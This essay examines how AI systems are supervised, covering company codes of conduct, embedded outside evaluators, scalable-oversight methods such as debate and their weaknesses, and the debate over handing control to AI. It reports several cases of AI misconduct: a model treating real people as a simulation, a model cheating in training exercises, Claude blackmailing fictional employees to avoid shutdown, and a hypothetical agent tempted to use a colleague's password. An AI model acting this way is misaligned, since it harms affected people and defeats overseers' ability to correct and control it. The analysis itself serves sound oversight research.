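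One of OpenAI's new top-level rules addresses the mistake Claude Mythos 5 made in July, when it treated real people as part of an exercise. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions side effects rather than all effects. He also objects that OpenAI no longer lists misaligned goals and errors of execution as separate sources of risk. He is right to object, because bad aims and misjudged consequences need different remedies.

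Microsoft leaves its models the least room to use their own judgement. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the draft code that the company published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a reason for this kind of caution when he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. Because the ranking is fixed, a model cannot earn an exception through good conduct. However, Microsoft plans to revise the draft before using it to guide development from 2027.

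The three documents often lead to the same action. Suppose an agent has to publish a report by five o'clock, but the system denies it permission, and it has come across a colleague's password. Microsoft would have the agent fail the task. OpenAI forbids the model to get around restrictions indirectly and tells it to ask or offer a safer alternative. Anthropic tells Claude that reporting failure is much better than subverting a safeguard.

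The guidelines would be more likely to diverge if the obstacle were a note reading "do not publish before Friday's review" and the review had been cancelled. A model following Anthropic's or OpenAI's guidance would consider the note's purpose, and might conclude that it no longer applied or check with someone. Microsoft's rule favours stopping, which wastes an afternoon if the note is out of date but prevents harm if somebody cancelled the review by mistake.

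A model may not always follow its guidance. In January, Anthropic's constitution warned Claude to be especially careful, when it meets an obstacle, before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. Six months later, Mythos 5 concluded on poor grounds that a situation was unreal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully behave as the new Spec requires, and is looking for training methods that would help.

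### Assessors from outside

The employees who supervise an AI system work for a company that gains from giving it more to do. In October 2026, Anthropic brought in supervisors from outside the company. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six members of METR's staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

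OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes these agreements. The organisations are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

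An assessor inside the company can find things that an outsider would miss. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its models and, after seeing examples that the public version left out, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. But an assessor who may examine only one system will not come across problems in others.

The Rundown AI reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for this explanation.

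The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. An examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices or fine it if it refuses. METR can publish a warning, but the company decides whether to act on it.

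## How far AI systems resemble apprentices

When Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, it borrows one role from older forms of supervision. A broader comparison treats the AI system itself as an apprentice. As an argument, it has three steps:

1. Able but inexperienced people do less harm when more experienced people supervise them and free them in stages.
2. AI systems are able but inexperienced.
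3. So people should supervise AI systems and free them in stages.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third follows only if the conditions that made supervision work for people also hold for AI. In a good workshop, the master knew more than his apprentices and had only a few to watch. He could guess from their conduct in the shop how they would behave outside it. An apprentice gained judgement over the years, remained the same person, and suffered if the work went badly.

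The conclusion also combines two pieces of advice, and a missing condition may affect only one of them. If a model's behaviour under supervision reveals little about how it would act alone, that is a reason not to give it more freedom, but not a reason to stop supervising it. If supervisors cannot understand the work at all, supervision fails, and they can only limit what the system is able to do or not use it.

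### Supervisors who know less than the system

A master shoemaker could spot a bad seam at a glance, but the people who supervise AI increasingly can't judge its work that way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the model until "Claude began to leave me in awe."

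Mathematicians can check work that they could not have done themselves. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a computer can verify every step. A supervisor therefore doesn't need to be able to do the work if checking it is much easier. But no program can verify that a business plan is sound or that a safety proposal will help. Researchers call it scalable oversight when people or models supervise such work by a more capable system.

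One method is to split the task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal to train a model on a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Someone who could not judge the plan for a new hospital might still judge whether the wards are large enough and whether the budget adds up. But errors accumulate. If the plan is split into 50 questions and the person gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 50 right is about 61%. A fault in how the parts fit together may also not show up in any single answer.

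Another method is to train a strong model on labels from a weak one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4, then the company's best model, on answers from a model about as able as the much older GPT-2. Many of the answers were wrong. With a technique that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the model that had supplied the labels. GPT-4 already had most of the ability it needed, and the weaker model's answers served mainly to specify the task.

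A strong model trained by a weaker teacher can ignore the teacher's random mistakes, but it may learn the systematic ones. If the teacher always prefers answers that sound confident, the model can learn to sound confident. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore proposes asking the teacher to criticise answers instead of grading them, since someone who could not grade a whole proof may still notice a step that does not follow. Strong models improved when trained on such criticism, but the results depended heavily on its quality.

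In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tried it with human judges, who answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Some of the advantage probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise see.

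Debate has helped less reliably when the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker one judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the criticism, not just summarise it. Five combinations are too few to establish this as a rule.

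Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
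| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after questioning a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, weighted vote of several judges after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

The first row shows a real improvement, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but in most settings the weaker AI judges showed no improvement comparable to the people's. This matters because companies would like to automate the judging.

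Judges also have biases that a debater could learn to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained judges are prone to anchoring and hindsight bias. Training models through debate has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate made models less likely to cheat for higher scores and another in which debaters learned to manipulate the judge.

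A more worrying result for the comparison with apprentices comes from a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, supervision succeeded most often in Debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early even to rank methods for supervising agents' open-ended work.

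The best reply is that supervisors rarely need to know more about everything than the people they supervise. A hospital's board cannot perform surgery, but it can demand records, hire outside surgeons to review them and suspend a surgeon whose patients keep dying. Similarly, people can insist that AI systems deliver work in a form they can check, such as a proof in Lean. This is a good answer where such a form exists and the company will accept the delay.

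### Seneca and Nero

A supervisor who knows more than the pupil also needs to be able to stop him. In AD 49 Agrippina, the wife of the emperor Claudius, had the philosopher Seneca brought back from exile to teach her son Nero, who was 11. Nero became emperor at 16. Seneca wrote his speeches and ran much of the government with Burrus, the commander of the imperial guard. The historian Tacitus, writing about sixty years later, reports that the two men agreed to keep Nero in check with permitted pleasures if he would not choose virtue.

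Ancient writers thought the early years of Nero's reign went fairly well, although Tacitus says Nero poisoned his stepbrother within months of taking power. Seneca's essay *On Clemency*, addressed to Nero, praised mercy in a ruler whom nobody could punish. In 59 Nero had his mother killed, and Seneca helped him justify the killing to the Senate. Seneca lost his influence when Burrus died in 62. He asked to retire and offered to give back his wealth, but Nero refused. In 65 Nero accused Seneca of joining a plot and ordered him to kill himself.

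Seneca always had far more experience than Nero, but once Nero took power, Seneca could supervise him only as long as Nero tolerated it, and Seneca kept his position partly by giving way. Nero had gone from pupil to emperor in a single day, with no stage in between at which anyone could have held him back. A slower rise might not have helped if his aims were bad, but it would have given others a chance to discover those aims.

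AI companies can still switch their systems off, which Seneca could not do with Nero. A master who sent an apprentice home lost one worker, but switching off an AI system is becoming more disruptive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

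### Thousands of copies

AI systems may also differ from apprentices in number and speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects companies to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, 10,000 copies would do 100,000 hours of human work in an hour. Even if a supervisor could check each hour of that work in one minute, checking all of it would take almost 1,700 hours.

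AI systems could check each other as fast as they work, but they may share the same faults. Amodei gives this as a reason to doubt that many AI systems will keep one another in check as people do. Companies train their models in similar ways, often from a small number of base models, so these training methods could fail in all of them at once.

But identical copies also help the supervisor. A developer who finds a fault in one copy can stop them all, whereas a master had to correct each apprentice's bad habits separately. Finding a shared fault also takes no more checking when there are more copies. If the fault affects one action in 1,000, a random sample of 5,000 actions has a 99% chance of including at least one case.

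If an AI system gets one action in 1,000 wrong, its copies will have made about 1,000 errors by the time they have taken a million actions. A developer can reduce that number by testing a few copies first, which a master could not do with an apprentice. But a small test would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one action in ten million, and that fault would occur about 100 times in a billion actions. That would be tolerable if the fault were a spelling mistake, but not if it were a dangerous change to a power grid.

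### Conduct under supervision

Even with people, behaviour under supervision is an imperfect guide to behaviour without it. Teenage drivers, for example, had far more crashes and near-crashes once they drove alone. AI models may likewise behave better when they notice they are being tested. But developers, unlike parents, can put a model through one situation hundreds of times and change a single detail, or study its internal workings. Amodei compares studying a model's internal workings to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding the part that will soon break. So far such research can reveal some faults, but it cannot show that a model has none.

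A stronger reply is that supervision of AI need not end. A licensed driver drives where no examiner can see, so the examiner has to predict how the driver will behave. A company can keep recording and checking an AI agent's actions for as long as it uses the agent, so it depends less on prediction. This works well for mistakes that can be undone. If an agent could do something irreversible, the company needs to know beforehand whether it will.

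### Experience and successors

An apprentice in his fifth year was the same person who had started in his first, with four years of mistakes to learn from. An AI model does most of its learning before release. It can keep notes on past tasks, but its judgement changes mainly when the developer trains a new version, which is a different system. The old version's good record is therefore not enough reason to trust the new one.

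Small changes in training can have large effects. In an experiment that Amodei describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but gave it exercises in which cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to misbehave in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by inviting it to cheat and explaining that this would help them understand the exercises. They would not have learned from an earlier model's good record that the instruction not to cheat was dangerous.

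Still, some trust in an earlier model can reasonably carry over to a new one with similar training, and the new model can earn the rest quickly. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that retraining has introduced a fault that appears in one task in 1,000, then 3,000 tasks without the fault reduce that chance to about 0.5%. Many copies working at once might finish those tasks in a day. An apprentice needed longer, partly because one person could complete far fewer tasks in that time.

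The calculation covers only faults that can appear in the test tasks. Amodei thinks hidden faults are especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do much more, including conceal what they are doing. A weaker model's clean record is then of little use, since that model never had the opportunity to do these things. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported by The Straits Times, every new Claude model speeds up work on the next, so there may also be less time to watch each version.

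### A stake in the outcome

An apprentice who overturned a boat on the Thames could drown with his passengers, and one who stole could lose his trade, but an AI agent that ruins a hospital's records has no career to lose. Amodei argues that risks like the apprentice's have protected the world from some of its most capable people. He reasons that anyone skilled enough to release a plague is probably highly educated, with a promising career and "a lot to lose," so few people have both the ability and the wish to cause mass death.

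He fears that AI will give an expert's ability to people who want to do harm but have always lacked the skill. He mentions exceptions who already had it, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years during his bombing campaign. The argument is plausible, though it is supported by cases rather than figures. It also means that supervisors have to watch the person giving the instructions as well as the model.

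But a stake can tempt as well as restrain. Most of the promises in an indenture protected the master from the apprentice's own interests, such as gambling debts or trading on the side. A system that wants nothing for itself has no reason to steal, but current models sometimes behave as if they do want something. Amodei reports that when Claude was told in a laboratory test that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown.

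The law can also give the company a stake by making it pay for the harm its systems do. The company then has the same kind of reason to be careful as a master whose own materials were at risk. This works less well when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when the person who saves money by reducing supervision is not the one in danger, as happened with boats on the Thames.

### The case for AI that is smart but not wise

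If people cannot tell whether an AI system has good judgement, they could decide not to rely on its judgement at all. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom, argues for this. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition, and gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of the program immediately suggests strong moves for a given position but cannot explain them. Another part works through what would happen after each move.

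On this view, early AI systems should be good at the second kind of thinking, starting from widely shared moral beliefs and showing step by step what follows from them, as the philosopher Peter Singer does. The essay contrasts this with an AI resembling the Dalai Lama, full of insights that nobody can verify. People would check the reasoning and make the moral judgements themselves. Much later, if the systems had proved trustworthy, people might let them make important decisions without explaining each one.

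This suits a system that advises a minister who has a month to decide, but it suits an agent that works overnight much less well, because rules and explicit arguments don't cover every case. In Aristotle's example, a person can know that all heavy water is bad and still fail to notice that the water in the cup is heavy. Amodei gives a similar reason for training Claude on values rather than a long list of rules.

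The AlphaGo example also weakens the case. The essay accepts that there are far too many possible games for the program to search without its intuitive part. An AI system that reasons in writing must likewise select which considerations to write down, and the person checking it sees only those. Anyone could read Mythos 5's reasons for treating a real software maintainer as simulated, but they were still bad and all supported the same conclusion.

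The proposal is more convincing for some parts of judgement than for others. An AI system can work well when people choose its goals. But the system itself must be able to detect when it should stop and refer a case to them. Otherwise, they will not see the cases they are supposed to judge.

### Whether supervision should ever end

The adolescence in the title of Amodei's essay is humanity's, not AI's. He begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He thinks people are about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether their institutions are mature enough to use it. Unlike an apprentice, humanity has no older mentor to learn from.

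He also compares Claude to a child, and its constitution to a letter that a dead parent has left for a child to open as an adult. If we combine the two images, an adolescent is raising a child who may soon be the more capable of the two. That could be a reason to proceed slowly, but someone who trusted the child more than the adolescent could also take it as a reason to let the child take over.

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether that should happen. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reacted to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 22 November by saying he expected models to become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems build ever better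 successors. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote.

Wang also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months as evidence that companies have a choice. But Meta expects to invest at least $135 billion this year, largely in AI infrastructure.

A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called giving AI control a "terrible idea." He thought it could happen by accident as well as on purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The Straits Times reports that he also said curing cancer in exchange for people's say over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch."

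Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving cause avoidable deaths, and that the same would apply to any decision AI makes better. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, but he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

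Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. He rejected the first, however efficient it might be, just as a dictator's speed would not justify giving up self-government. His view of the second was mixed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thought letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole programs was often clearly desirable and would save many lives.

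He also accepted that society might want limits on AI that builds its own successors, but did not say where those limits should be. He did not expect Claude to be able to build its successors safely entirely by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

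Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject government by AI, and all three work for companies that are automating more and more work. Amodei's distinction resembles how hospitals trust a doctor with one procedure at a time. A good record at lumbar punctures justifies letting the doctor do them alone, but not letting the doctor run the hospital. Similarly, a self-driving car's safety record shows that it can drive, but doesn't help decide where its passengers should want to go.

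AI systems that are given enough tasks can end up governing in practice. If AI systems write the software, design the drugs and recommend which projects to fund, the officials who sign the decisions may no longer understand them well enough to refuse. Building the next AI system is also a task, but whoever does it influences the aims of every later system.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects humans to lose control to AI. The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"...* (2026) that he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he urged an audience to reject it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want rule by AI but saw no alternative, and who thought this outcome much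 better than everyone dying.

If supervision of a task ends too early, people can usually bring it back. A hospital can withdraw a doctor's permission to work unsupervised, and a city can take unsafe cars off its roads. But people who hand over government may not be able to take it back, because they would also have handed over the power to do so. Rome got rid of Nero only in AD 68, after provincial governors rebelled and his own guard deserted him.
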